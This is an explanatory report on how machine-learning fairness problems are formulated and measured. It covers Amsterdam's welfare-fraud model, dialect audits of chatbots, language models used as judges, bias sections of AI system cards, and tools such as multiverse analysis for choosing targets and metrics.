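The formalism trap is a failure to account for parts of fairness that mathematics cannot capture. Fairness can depend on the reason for a decision as well as the result. In US law, firing someone because of their race is illegal, but firing the same person for another reason may be legal. Many of the rules that people wrote for the credit model were also about reasons, because they said what the bank should be allowed to consider. Fairness also depends on context, and people keep arguing about what it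 requires. A formula fixes one answer, and developers may then treat the matter as settled.

Amsterdam avoided much of the framing trap. The city compared the model with its caseworkers, had an employee check each flagged application before a full investigation, and planned to train staff not to trust the model too much. The formalism trap fits the case better. The city defined bias as a gap between groups, and that gap is zero whether a model wrongly flags 1% of every group or 30% of every group. The definition therefore did not cover the council's complaint that the system was disproportionate.

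Other measurements could have helped address that complaint, such as how many people the city would investigate needlessly for each fraud it found. The city shared some of the council's concern, since it was trying to reduce needless investigations. But such measurements could not settle whether the city should score applicants at all. Selbst and colleagues describe a "solutionism trap," in which people fail to consider that the best solution may not involve technology. They recommend asking first whether a technical solution is appropriate. Amsterdam had worked on the project for about two years before it consulted the council.

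The pilot's failure doesn't prove that Selbst and colleagues are right. They make a conceptual argument, mostly with examples from criminal justice. The pilot may have failed for ordinary technical reasons. A model with a better cutoff and more stable results might have passed every test the city set, but the council would probably still have opposed it.

### What the partial measurement achieved

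Even so, the city ended the project after its own bias tests could not rule out discrimination. It had continued after the council, which represents welfare recipients, sent a letter telling it to stop. Groot Wassink later said that it would have been very hard to justify a pilot that showed "enormous bias". The tests also found evidence of bias among caseworkers. According to van der Vliet, the council had always considered caseworkers' decisions discriminatory.

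Selbst and colleagues also allow for partial measurements, but encourage researchers who cannot study the whole social setting to state clearly what their results leave out. In Amsterdam, the tests left out parents, and Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that equal results for migrants overall could hide unfair treatment of migrant women. The tests could also reveal some harm only after it had happened, since the checks in the live pilot, unlike the early ones, had consequences for applicants.

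Stopping the model didn't remove the bias the city had found in its caseworkers. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that going back to the old process was also a decision. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but by June 2025 had postponed it several times.

### Can affected people's preferences set the standard?

If practitioners' metrics miss what affected people care about, one remedy would be to let them choose the metrics. The credit studies show affected people can make such choices, but the studies don't provide a standard a bank could adopt. Their analyses covered 26 and 18 people, all judging the same old dataset. In the first study, most participants were under 40, and all but one of the 30 recruits had a university degree. Nobody's own loan was at stake, and 16 of the 30 recruits had never applied for a loan.

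The participants also disagreed with each other. Those who picked gender matched it with seven kinds of metric, and five participants didn't pick it. The bank could use the most popular choices, but Luo and colleagues warn that this would not protect anyone from prejudices that most people share. It could instead ask participants to negotiate, but that takes time and may end in deadlock.

People's answers also depend on how and when someone asks. Ten of the 26 participants changed their ranking of features by the end of the session, and the Danish interviewees moved from talking about individuals to talking about groups when they had a list to judge. Changing one's mind after some thought is reasonable, but it means a quick survey may record a view that people would soon revise.

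Both credit studies also started with a model and asked people how to judge it. Advocates for welfare recipients in Amsterdam had more freedom to say what they wanted, and much of what they asked for had nothing to do with the model. They wanted the city to deal with rising living costs, the burden of documenting every change in a person's circumstances, and officials' distrust of people on benefits. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had never applied.

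## What changes when the system writes text or makes images instead of decisions?

The credit model and Amsterdam's fraud model made predictions that someone could later check against a record. Generative systems, which write text or make images, often produce output that no one can simply mark right or wrong. If someone asks a chatbot how to dispute a bill, many different replies could be good. An image generator that shows a man when asked for a doctor hasn't made a mistake, but a hundred men in a row would suggest a problem.

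The company may not know which groups its users belong to, and the people it harms may not be users. For example, a chatbot that writes a story in which every immigrant is a thief does representational harm to immigrants, including those who have never used it. Teams working on search and image captioning were already short of suitable metrics in 2019.

Unequal treatment of dialects is easier to test for than some other fairness concerns. People often use a chatbot without mentioning their race or where they grew up, but everyone writes in some dialect, as Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) point out in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*. A quality-of-service harm occurs when a system works less well for some people than for others, so a company with a shopping assistant might ask whether it serves speakers of different dialects equally well.

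### The choices behind one question about dialect

To answer with numbers, the company must choose prompts (the messages it sends to the assistant), decide what makes one answer worse than another, find a person or program to judge the answers, and combine the judgments. Here are two reasonable ways to do it.

| Choice | Test A: single questions | Test B: whole tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | The same questions, rewritten into each dialect by software | Tasks that speakers of each dialect complete in their own words |
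| What counts as worse | A wrong answer | The customer doesn't get what they came for |
| Who or what judges | A researcher with the product page open | An automatic check of the shop's database |
| How to combine the results | The share of wrong answers in each dialect | The share of completed tasks in each group of speakers |

The two tests could disagree. If the assistant misreads a question in one dialect, test A records a mistake, but a real customer might rephrase the question and still get the right jacket. An assistant could also answer every standalone question correctly but lose track in a long conversation, which only test B would reveal.

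Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke ran something close to test A on Rufus, Amazon's shopping chatbot. They used software based on linguists' records of grammar to rewrite Amazon's published example questions in five dialects. They had 720 prompts in total, including the Standard American English originals and versions with typos or missing punctuation. They then marked each answer for incorrectness and "unsureness", meaning that Rufus asked for clarification or claimed not to have some information.

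Prompts in African American English got significantly more incorrect answers than prompts in Standard American English, but the rate of unsure answers did not differ significantly. A company that tracked only how often its assistant was unsure could have missed the problem. Much of the problem came from one grammatical rule of the dialect, which lets speakers leave out the verb "to be". When a question about a product included the verb, as in "Is this jacket machine washable?", Rufus got 6 of 108 wrong. When the question left it out, Rufus got 25 of 36 wrong, because it searched for other products instead of answering.

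In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran something closer to test B. They asked people to use an assistant built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to complete tasks such as returning an order. Speakers of Standard American English completed 50.6% of their tasks and speakers of African American English 39.4%. Among people aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%, though that age group included only 22 speakers of African American English. The overall gap remained after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. But all the Standard American English speakers were white and all the African American English speakers were Black, so other differences between the two groups may have contributed to the gap.

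Developers often save money on such tests by having a second language model play the customer. Seshadri and colleagues had chosen tasks on which simulated customers succeeded half the time on average. Real speakers of Standard American English succeeded at almost exactly that rate, but real speakers of African American English succeeded about 11 percentage points less often. A developer who tested only with simulated customers would have missed the gap between the two groups.

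### Whose English, and in whose mouth?

Prompts from real people have problems too. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a translation into Standard American English by paid online workers. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke had already criticised this dataset. The translators followed instructions to correct punctuation and remove emoticons, and some also removed swear words they had been told to keep. In more than 10% of the pairs, the original contained more swearing than the translation, so swearing rather than dialect may explain why a model rates an original as ruder.

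Software avoids that problem but may produce sentences nobody would write. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) cites evidence that synthetic dialect understates the effects on real speakers. Audits with rewritten prompts also show how a system treats a kind of text, which isn't quite the same as how it treats a group of people.

It is also unclear what a good answer would sound like. In the same paper, five of six models favoured "I'm going to stay in my room" over "Imma stay in my room" after "But I ain't doing no dishes". Someone who wanted help finishing that message would get an ending that doesn't sound like them. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever, 2026), three model configurations continued 100 excerpts from recorded conversations, and all three used less of the dialect than the human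 speakers did.

A customer may not want a shopping assistant to imitate their dialect. In *DialectLLM* (2026), native speakers of several dialects strongly preferred assistant replies without features such as "youse", which they accepted from users. An assistant that always replies in Standard American English could therefore fail a test of how much dialect it produces and still please the dialect's speakers. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke similarly note that declining to give a direct answer may be a fault in a shopping assistant but a virtue in a tutor.

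### How the same answers can pass and fail

After marking every answer, the company still has to combine the marks. Suppose it sends its assistant 100 questions, each in both Standard American English and African American English. The assistant gets 70 right in both dialects, 10 only in Standard American English, 10 only in African American English, and 10 in neither. Its accuracy is 80% in each dialect, so the company could report that it found no gap.

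The company could also look only at the 80 questions that the assistant got right in Standard American English, to see whether people lose correct answers when they switch dialect. The assistant got 70 of these right in African American English, or 87.5%, a drop of 12.5 points. Both calculations are correct, but the second can't show gains because it leaves out the questions that the assistant got wrong in Standard American English.

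*Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) reports that models' accuracy fell on average when researchers rewrote questions in other dialects, and fell more steeply on questions the models had answered correctly in Standard American English. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, accuracy on those questions fell by 7 to 20 points for Singaporean and African American English.

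A similar choice affected which model looked most biased in Kondapally and colleagues' study. They had three models rate each tweet from 1 to 5 for 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. Their first measure averages the rating differences within pairs of tweets, then divides that average by how much the differences vary. In the averaging, a pair that favours one dialect can cancel out a pair that favours the other. On this measure, the bias of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, was weak on 75% of the traits, a larger share than for either of the other models. But when they averaged the size of the differences regardless of direction, Llama had the largest gaps.

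To tell whether a model is biased against African American English, practitioners need to know which dialect gets lower ratings. If the concern is that a person's rating depends on how they phrase things, the size of the gap may matter more than its direction. But size can't be negative, so random variation alone will produce some gap. Comparing the gap between dialects with the gap between two phrasings in the same dialect would show how much of it is due to dialect.

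### From a broad concept to a measurement

Social scientists have spent more than fifty years measuring ideas that people disagree about, such as democracy and ideology. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that evaluating generative AI is the same kind of task. They adapt a framework by the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier that divides measurement into four levels. Their main example is text that demeans social groups. The last column applies the levels to dialect.

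| Level | Demeaning text | Dialect |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept: everything people might mean | Every way that text could demean any group | Every way that an assistant could serve some speakers worse |
| Systematized concept: an explicit definition tied to things people can observe | How often an output uses certain patterns about chosen groups, such as likening them to animals or a disease | How often the assistant gives wrong answers about products in each of two dialects |
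| Measurement instruments: the tools and procedures | Trained annotators, written guidelines and a rule for adding up their counts | Matched questions, a marking guide and a rule for combining the marks |
| Measurements: the results | A count for each output | A share of wrong answers for each dialect |

Practitioners move down the table by defining the concept, building the instruments and applying them. They then check the results using the same seven kinds of construct validity that Jacobs and Wallach recommend for predictive models. For instance, if speakers of the dialect often complain about an assistant that scores well, the definition or the marking may be wrong.

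Wallach and colleagues think practitioners often jump straight from the background concept to an instrument. They give the example of StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks (standard tests) from 2020 and 2021 meant to measure stereotyping. Both came with only a broad definition of a stereotype, so the online workers who wrote the test items had to decide for themselves whether, say, a factually true generalisation counts as one.

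Writing the definition down first also lets more people take part. Few people outside the field can criticise a scoring script, but a disabled person can easily point out that a definition of demeaning text leaves out calling disabled people "inspirational". A speaker of African American English might reasonably object that counting wrong answers misses condescending ones. An earlier study by Fleisig and colleagues found more condescension in replies to several less privileged dialects.

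Teams that use the framework still have to choose a definition, and every definition leaves something out. Wallach and colleagues acknowledge that choosing some groups gives others a lower priority. They also warn that a company that uses its measurements to suppress demeaning text might censor people who want help writing about their own experiences. They offer a worked example and an argument, but no evidence that teams who follow the steps produce better evaluations.

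### Why practitioners don't use the tests that exist

Researchers have published dozens of datasets, metrics and benchmarks for representational harms. Emma Harvey, who led the Rufus audit, also led a study of whether practitioners can use them, *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (Harvey, Sheng and colleagues, 2025). Between June and August 2024, the team interviewed 12 people who evaluate systems based on language models, such as chatbots and search engines. Most worked at large technology companies or AI startups.

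At most two of the 12 participants had used the same public instrument, and all 12 had rejected at least one because it didn't suit their needs. Five said they couldn't use any. One participant looked into a dataset for measuring gender bias in systems that detect hate speech, and found that many examples merely contained words about gender. Others kept finding wrong labels. Half of the participants were uncomfortable using any public benchmark, because a model may have seen the questions and answers in training.

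All the participants also found public tests too general. One needed to test workplace conversations, and another doubted that a ready-made list of racial stereotypes would match the problems of a particular product. Many built their own tests from private data, which outsiders can't examine.

One participant said that even after you get a number, you have to ask "when will this number become problematic?" Some participants gave low priority to measuring harms they had no clear way to fix. Few considered reliability when choosing an instrument, perhaps because they had already rejected so many for other reasons.

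Some of the obstacles participants mentioned were unrelated to the quality of the tests, such as data licences, customers' confidentiality and a lack of time to search for existing tests. One participant worked at an organisation that wanted a short list of cases a system must pass before release, and couldn't see how to reduce a large benchmark to the 30 cases that mattered. Another, who speaks a European language with few digital resources, considered making a test in that language but decided too few people would use the test.

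These interviews can't show how common each problem is. The researchers emailed 73 practitioners they didn't know but interviewed only one of them, and found the rest in other ways, including through their own contacts. People who had struggled with public tests may also have been more willing to talk. Harvey, Sheng and colleagues recommend separating the definition from the instrument, as Wallach and colleagues do, but this isn't independent support, because six of the seven researchers on the interview study also worked on the Wallach paper.

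### When a language model is the judge

Having people read thousands of answers is slow and expensive, so developers often have another language model grade them. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) question the assumptions that a model can stand in for human judges, evaluate well, make large-scale testing possible, and save money.

Developers usually defend a model judge by showing that its scores correlate with people's, but the human scores may be poor. Chehbouni and colleagues looked at three papers that tested judges against the same human ratings of summary fluency. One gave the model no definition of fluency, one gave its own, and one used the original definition but added a confusing reference to "disfluency". The papers also used different scales. A correlation in these cases doesn't show that the people and the model were judging the same thing.

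A judge can also confuse criteria, such as fluency and relevance, or favour longer answers and answers from models in its own family. In one study they cite, adding an apology to unsafe text could lead a judge to classify it as harmless. In another, judgments shifted when the text included markers of someone's identity. They found few studies of identity bias in judges, although it is the bias that matters most for a fairness assessment.

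A model judge's scores can correlate highly with human scores even when the judge is biased against a dialect. Suppose people give scores of 2, 3, 4 and 5 equally often to answers in each of two dialects. A model judge gives the same scores as people in one dialect and scores every answer in the other one point lower. Its scores have a correlation of 0.91 with the human scores, but its average is one point lower for the second dialect, while the human averages are equal.

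Newer tests suggest that model judges often get the direction of a bias right but its size wrong. In *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026), people and models rated how socially sensitive jokes were on a five-point scale. Both gave higher ratings to jokes by privileged speakers aimed at marginalised listeners, but the difference was 0.58 points for people, 0.87 for a Llama model and 1.11 for GPT-4o. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) also reports that human bias ratings followed a judge's but covered a narrower range. Such judges may help a team find answers worth reading, but the team should check their scores against people's before applying a threshold to them.

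Agreement also depends on what the judge assesses. In *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), the judge's scores correlated with people's average scores at 0.56 for how technical an answer was, but only 0.42 for how helpful it was. People agreed with each other even less. When they disagree because they have different experiences of a dialect or an insult, averaging their scores or replacing them with a model removes a difference that the assessment should report.

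Language models used as judges seem particularly risky for questions about dialect. Kondapally and colleagues found that models generally showed more bias against African American English when they rated both versions of a tweet side by side than when they rated each one alone. For DeepSeek-V3, average measured bias rose by about 52%. Developers often ask a judge to compare two answers, so the format alone could change the result. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that judges give inconsistent verdicts on matching material in different languages, and do worst in languages with few digital resources.

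A biased judge can also affect training. Developers use reward models to score possible answers, then train an assistant to produce answers that score well. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models matched human preferences about four percentage points less often for African American English and frequently gave it lower scores. An assistant trained with such a model might learn to avoid the dialect, and a judge with the same bias would rate that as an improvement.

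### What AI companies report about bias

When major AI companies release a new model, they publish a system card describing how they tested it. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, the section on bias and integrity covers political even-handedness, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering and election integrity. Anthropic used the same three headings in June.

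The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, from 2022, deals with the lack of a right answer by using multiple-choice questions. A typical question describes two people from different groups and asks which of them did something, such as stealing a phone. If the text doesn't say, the correct answer is that nobody can tell, and a model that picks the person who fits a stereotype is wrong. This makes bias easy to count, but it only covers bias about the people described in the questions, so a model could answer every question correctly and still give worse help to users who write in African American English.

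Political even-handedness is a different idea of fairness, which concerns how a model treats viewpoints rather than groups of people. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a test of whether a model responds to opposing political positions with equal depth, engagement and quality. Anthropic says it uses even-handedness as its standard when it trains and evaluates for bias. Fortune (2025) reported Anthropic's scores for several companies' models, which ranged from 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to 66% for Meta's Llama 4, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 94%. The article also described the commercial pressure behind such tests, including the Trump administration's procurement rules.

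A Claude model graded these answers, so Anthropic repeated part of the test with OpenAI's GPT-5 as the judge. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the results differed most for Llama 4. The two judges were applying different definitions of even-handedness. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one of them sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

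OpenAI has also tested for political bias, using 500 prompts and its own rules for how its models should behave. Windows Central's *OpenAI says GPT‑5 cuts political bias* notes that the industry has no agreed definition of such bias. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with the seven things the company considers most important to know about the model's safety. They cover topics such as cyberattacks, attempts to get round safeguards, and protections for teenagers, but include no results about bias between groups.

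Anthropic acknowledges in its September card that the quality of Claude's output varies by language, and reports multilingual tests among the model's capabilities, but no heading in the card mentions dialect. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) describes a test of ten models from several parts of the world. All ten associated speakers of African American English with more negative adjectives when the prompt was about a possible roommate, and nine did so when it was about a neighbour. According to the paper, no current deployment guidelines require companies to test for this before releasing a model.

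## What helps practitioners formulate the problem, and how well has it been tested?

Most help for practitioners starts after they have decided what to predict. The interview study *Measurement as Bricolage* identified only two systems designed to help people choose a target variable. Researchers have run few controlled tests of the remedies below, and the participants were mostly students or novices.

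### Choosing what to predict

Sivaraman, Buck and colleagues (2025) describe one of these systems, *Tempo*, which predicts future events from dated records such as hospital visits. They built it because experts usually see a model only when it is finished, and changing the target then means redoing much of the work. In Tempo, a data scientist writes short queries to specify whom the model covers, when it makes a prediction and which later outcome counts. The software quickly trains a rough model and uses simple rules to describe groups of cases, such as patients who spent many days in hospital in the past six months. Experts who don't write code can use these rules to criticise the model.

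The researchers tried Tempo in three projects. In one, a team wanted to predict which of 7,537 patients receiving health care at home would return to hospital within 30 days. Its first model had an AU-ROC of only 0.585, and Tempo showed that a history of heart failure, kidney disease and cancer was enough to approximate its predictions. A pharmacy expert said this was unsurprising and suggested looking for preventable readmissions. The team tried a model for kidney patients alone, but there were only 1,849 of them and the AU-ROC fell to 0.51, barely better than guessing.

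A clinical pharmacist then asked what a hospital would do with the predictions, since insurance largely determines where patients go when they leave. The question led to a new plan to compare patients sent home with those sent to nursing facilities, which might help doctors argue their case to insurers.

Sivaraman and colleagues acknowledge that although Tempo helped the team rule out weak ideas quickly, it didn't necessarily lead them to a workable one. The study had no comparison team working without Tempo, and none of the three projects assessed fairness between groups of people.

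The other system, FairTargetSim, does deal with fairness. Gala, Phillips-Brown and colleagues (2025) present it in *Fairness-Aware Interactive Target Variable Definition*. It lets people see how the definition of a "good employee" affects who gets hired. A user moves sliders to set how much memory, reasoning, attention, processing speed and self-restraint matter. The software applies these weights to real people's cognitive test scores, picks 100 "good employees" at random from the top 15%, and trains a model to find similar people. The user does this twice and compares the two models' selection rates and error rates by gender, age, education and nationality.

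The differences are often large, so the simulator could help a developer convince a manager that the choice of target matters. It can't show which definition is better, because nobody in the data did the job. Its creators list user studies as future work, so it is unclear whether using it changes which targets people choose.

### Does comparing more targets lead to a better choice?

Obermeyer and colleagues learned a lot by comparing three targets for health need, but they were looking for racial bias. *Risks and Opportunities in Human-Machine Teaming in Operationalizing Machine Learning Target Variables* (Guo, Gotz and Wang, 2026) tested what people do when software makes it easy to try many targets.

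The participants were 48 science and engineering students who had studied machine learning, 33 of whom had applied it to a real problem. In two tasks, they imagined building models to identify people whose studies or mental health had suffered during the COVID-19 pandemic. For each task, they had ten yes-or-no survey answers and could use one as the target or join two with "or", which gave them 55 options. The software trained a model for any option within moments and showed the model's true positive rate. Each student used two of the four versions of the software, one for each task.

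| What the software recommended | What students tended to choose |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Targets that were easier to predict but less relevant |
| The targets that models predicted best | Targets that were easier to predict but less relevant |
| The targets closest in meaning to the goal | More relevant targets that were harder to predict |
| Targets that no other option beat on both counts | More relevant targets that were harder to predict |

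Students who got no recommendations started with relevant targets and drifted towards ones that were easier to predict. They didn't seem to notice the drift, since students in all four conditions described their final choices as "moderately relevant". Guo and colleagues call this performance bias. It fits the interviews with data scientists, who often had a fixed cutoff for performance and a flexible one for validity.

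Showing a relevance score reduced the drift. The software calculated the score with a language model that compared each target's wording with the goal's. The scores agreed with people's judgments about as well as people agreed with each other. The pattern in the table also held when the researchers used the students' own judgments of relevance.

However, comparing wording can't reveal that a target is less accurate for one group. In the tutoring example, "failing grade" would get the same relevance score on both campuses, even though it misses half of the students in need on one of them. The researchers also picked survey answers for which relevance and performance conflicted. Professionals who know their field well may resist the drift better than students.

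### Planning the assessment

Barocas and colleagues offer practitioners choices and tradeoffs for designing a disaggregated evaluation, including why, when and how to do one and who should carry it out. The answers affect each other. A school that wants to catch problems before launch might ask its own staff to test the tutoring model on old records. If it wants to show parents that last year's places went to the right students, it would do better to have an outsider examine who received them.

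Madaio and colleagues' workshops come closest to testing these questions. The questions revealed disagreements about metrics but often couldn't settle them. Every team used the questions, however, so the workshops can't show how much the questions helped.

Researchers have also published checklists and templates for recording where a dataset came from or what a model is for. *Measurement as Bricolage* points out that no such guideline helps a team decide whether a problem formulation from one setting suits another. It suggests a form for comparing the two settings' goals, data and reasons for choosing the target. Such a form might have helped the essay-scoring team that borrowed its field's usual performance measure. There is no good evidence yet that filling in any checklist helps a team choose a better target or metric.

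Guides to choosing a metric are in a similar position. Carey and Wu wrote theirs to connect metrics with ideas from philosophy, sociology and law. They use three families of metrics that Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan proposed:

- Independence means that decisions are unrelated to group membership, as in selection-rate parity.
- Separation means that decisions are unrelated to group membership among people with the same true outcome, as in equalized odds.
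- Sufficiency means that outcomes are unrelated to group membership among people who got the same decision or score, as in equal precision.

A practitioner can use these families to work out which question a metric answers before looking at any formulas. The guide also explains why colleagues may misunderstand each other when they discuss "bias". In everyday and philosophical use, the word means an unfair preference, but a computer scientist may mean a systematic error, or a set of numbers inside a neural network that has nothing to do with fairness. The guide covers metrics for yes-or-no predictions, so it would be little help to a team working on image captions. Carey and Wu analyze published ideas and don't test whether the guide helps readers choose better metrics.

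### Advice inside the toolkit

Practitioners are more likely to read advice that comes with software they already use. *Fairness in Machine Learning*, part of the user guide for the Fairlearn toolkit, says that many harms come from the way people translate a real-world problem into a machine learning task. It summarises Jacobs and Wallach's seven kinds of construct validity and Selbst and colleagues' five traps. Although Fairlearn supplies fairness metrics, the guide also warns that a project may have no suitable metric.

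Parts of the guide address mistakes that practitioners made in Deng and colleagues' study. The developers explain that it may sometimes be better to include sensitive features, which many participants had removed or ignored. They also list two fairness conditions for numerical predictions, which could help people who would otherwise give up predicting grades. One of these, bounded group loss, requires the average error in every group to stay below some limit. The model in the earlier example, which predicts group B's grades two points too high, would violate a limit of one point.

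The developers define each kind of validity in a sentence or two and refer readers to Jacobs and Wallach for detailed examples. A practitioner with a deadline could skip the page. The developers report no test of whether reading the guide changes how people formulate problems. One fairly easy test would be to repeat the tutoring task with two groups of newcomers and give the guidance to only one group.

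### Running every defensible version

Even careful practitioners make choices they could reasonably have made differently. In a multiverse analysis, they run every defensible version and look at all the results. Psychologists introduced the method after researchers failed to reproduce many published findings in psychology.

Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023), in *One Model Many Scores*, adapted multiverse analysis to fairness, using US census data to predict which people on low incomes had public health insurance. They listed nine decisions a developer would make, such as whether to leave out race, how to group ages and which algorithm to use, and trained a model for each of the 61,440 combinations. They then compared racial groups using the equalized odds difference, which is the largest gap between any two groups in either the true positive rate or the false positive rate. It ranges from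 0 (no gap) to 1 (the largest possible gap).

The models' fairness scores covered the whole range from 0 to 1, but most models performed about equally well overall. How the records were divided into training and test sets mattered most, though few people would think of this as a fairness decision. It accounted for 37.5% of the variation in the fairness scores, and its interaction with the cutoff accounted for another 31%.

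The researchers also evaluated each finished model in 28 ways without changing its predictions. They varied which people they tested it on, whether they left out some groups, and whether they compared every racial group separately or the largest group with everyone else. For 94.5% of the models, the fairness score varied by at least 0.9 depending on the evaluation. One model scored 0.638 on the original evaluation and a perfect 0 on another.

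A small example shows how grouping alone can do this. Suppose a tutoring model selects these students.

| | Students in need | Students in need whom the model selects | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest group | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| Group B | 30 | 27 | 90% |
| Group C | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| Groups B and C together | 40 | 32 | 80% |

A school that compares the largest of the three groups with everyone else will find no gap, but if it compares all three separately, it will find a gap of 40 percentage points between groups B and C. Simson and colleagues use the term "fairness hacking" for deliberately searching for an evaluation that makes a model look fair. Publishing the results of every version of the evaluation would make this harder.

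The figure of 94.5% probably overstates how much honest evaluations would differ. The researchers strongly discourage leaving out groups and included that option partly to show its effects. Some racial categories were also tiny, and the smallest made up about 0.01% of the training data. If a category contains only one person with the outcome, its true positive rate can only be 0% or 100%, so chance alone can produce a large gap. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026), which applies multiverse analysis to social science, recommends explaining why each option is considered defensible. It also found that many choices had been left to software defaults.

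The census study has a more basic limit, because all its versions had the same target and metric. A school could add failing grades, absences and teachers' referrals as alternative targets, and would learn something if the verdict changed with the target. But if all three targets missed the same students, every version could give the same wrong verdict.

Computation need not be an obstacle, since a random 1% of the models was enough to identify the most important decisions. Interpreting the results may be harder, as researchers still don't agree on how to draw useful conclusions from them, according to *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (2026). Someone also has to decide which options to include, and Simson, Draxler and colleagues (2025) have tried asking members of the public to help narrow the list. The census study demonstrates the method on one dataset but doesn't test whether practitioners who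 use it make better decisions.

### Writing down what causes what

A causal diagram can reveal problems that a multiverse analysis misses. The practitioner draws an arrow from each cause to its effect, including causes that nobody has recorded. In the tutoring example, "need for tutoring" and "how strictly the campus marks" would both have arrows to "failing grade". The second arrow shows that grades could differ between campuses even if need doesn't, so the school has reason to look for evidence about marking. Pfohl and colleagues' work on comparing groups depends on similar assumptions about causes.

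Several of the data scientists interviewed for *Measurement as Bricolage* wanted a tool to help them list causes of an outcome that are unrelated to the construct. That tool doesn't seem to exist yet. The software package DoWhy helps people reason about causes in their data, but its developers didn't design it for formulating prediction tasks. A causal diagram also contains only the causes someone thought of, so a practitioner who has never heard about the lenient campus may not draw an arrow for it.

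### When an AI assistant does the analysis

AI assistants can now write and run the code for an analysis, which makes it easier to try alternatives, but they also make choices that the user may never see. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a teacher who asks an assistant for the price of a school trip to an aquarium. The assistant finds a real price on the aquarium's website but assumes that all the children live in the state. The teacher checks the website and the budget but still faces a surcharge on arrival. An assistant could make the same kind of mistake by using failing grades to measure "need" and correctly reporting that the model predicts those grades well.

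The researchers tested whether people notice such choices. They showed 48 novice analysts AI-generated analyses of two questions, including whether having children affects how often people have extramarital affairs. For one question, each participant saw a single result from the extreme end of the range that reasonable analyses had produced. For the other, they saw three or nine results, with the choices behind each one. Participants reported their beliefs before and after seeing the results.

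People moved their beliefs further towards the extreme result when they saw only that result. When they saw several results, the share of the distance they moved from their first belief towards the result on display was about 28 percentage points lower. Seeing several results also took over two minutes longer and required more effort. Seeing nine results helped little more than seeing three.

As in the toxic comment study, participants rarely thought of alternatives themselves. When asked what they would do next, only six suggested a specific change to the variables or the model, and ten others made a vague suggestion such as trying different models.

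Human experts had worked out the alternatives in this experiment. Having an AI assistant generate them would save time, but Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues warn that it could also help researchers produce many results and pick the one they want, which is how fairness hacking works. The experiment covered data analysis in general, so it may not predict how people would respond to several fairness results.

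It also took the question as given, as did the study of students choosing targets, and neither tested whether an assistant would object to a poor formulation. Researchers could test this directly by giving assistants the Portuguese student records, asking for a model to allocate tutoring, and counting how many ask what "need" means before using the grades. Until someone runs such a test, practitioners have little reason to rely on an assistant to question their framing. Faster prototyping could make formulations worse if professionals, like the students, drift towards predictable targets.

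### Should practitioners plan or improvise?

These remedies reflect a disagreement about method. Jacobs, Wallach and others bring an approach from the social sciences in which practitioners define the construct before deciding how to measure it. Some researchers go further and recommend pre-registration, where practitioners fix the whole problem formulation before training a model. *Measurement as Bricolage*, an interview study, argues that data scientists can seldom work this way because they have to start from existing data. It argues that strict pre-registration would be like "blindfolding" people who need to try things out, and recommends tools that support improvisation instead.

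The planners are right that a team needs something to judge its changes against. If nobody has written down what "need" means, each new target can seem close enough to the last, and the team can drift far from the original question without deciding to. CarCorp's target, for example, moved from good leads to credit scores above 500. The students in Guo and colleagues' experiment drifted even with a written goal, so a definition alone may not be enough.

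The improvisers are right that a team can't foresee everything. The home health team learned that its kidney model wouldn't work by building it, and defining preventable readmission wouldn't have revealed the problem. Improvising can also produce good measurements, such as the estimate of reading ability from an early mathematics lesson. But the participant who made that estimate said the team would have collected reading scores if it had unlimited access to data. The interviewers also support their case by comparing this work to city planning and software development, where they say rigid plans have often failed. These comparisons are suggestive, but they don't show that improvised measurements are more accurate.

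The two sides mostly disagree about how much to fix in advance. The interviewers propose that teams set minimum standards for validity, performance and other criteria before they start, and then change the target as often as they like. For example, the school could ask experienced tutors to assess a sample of students on each campus, and require any target to identify at least 70% of the students the tutors think need help. Failing grades would miss that standard on the lenient campus, where they identify only half of those students, no matter how well a model predicted the grades. The school could then try absences or referrals against the same standard.

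A team can choose a target by trial and error, but a fairness assessment probably needs stricter planning, because a team that chooses its groups and metric after seeing the results can make almost any model look fair. To avoid this, the team could explore on one set of records, commit to its groups and metric, and report the result from another set. This wouldn't reveal a flaw that both sets share, such as lenient marking, so the team would still need outside evidence such as the tutors' judgments. Nobody has yet compared teams that work this way with teams that plan everything in advance or improvise throughout.
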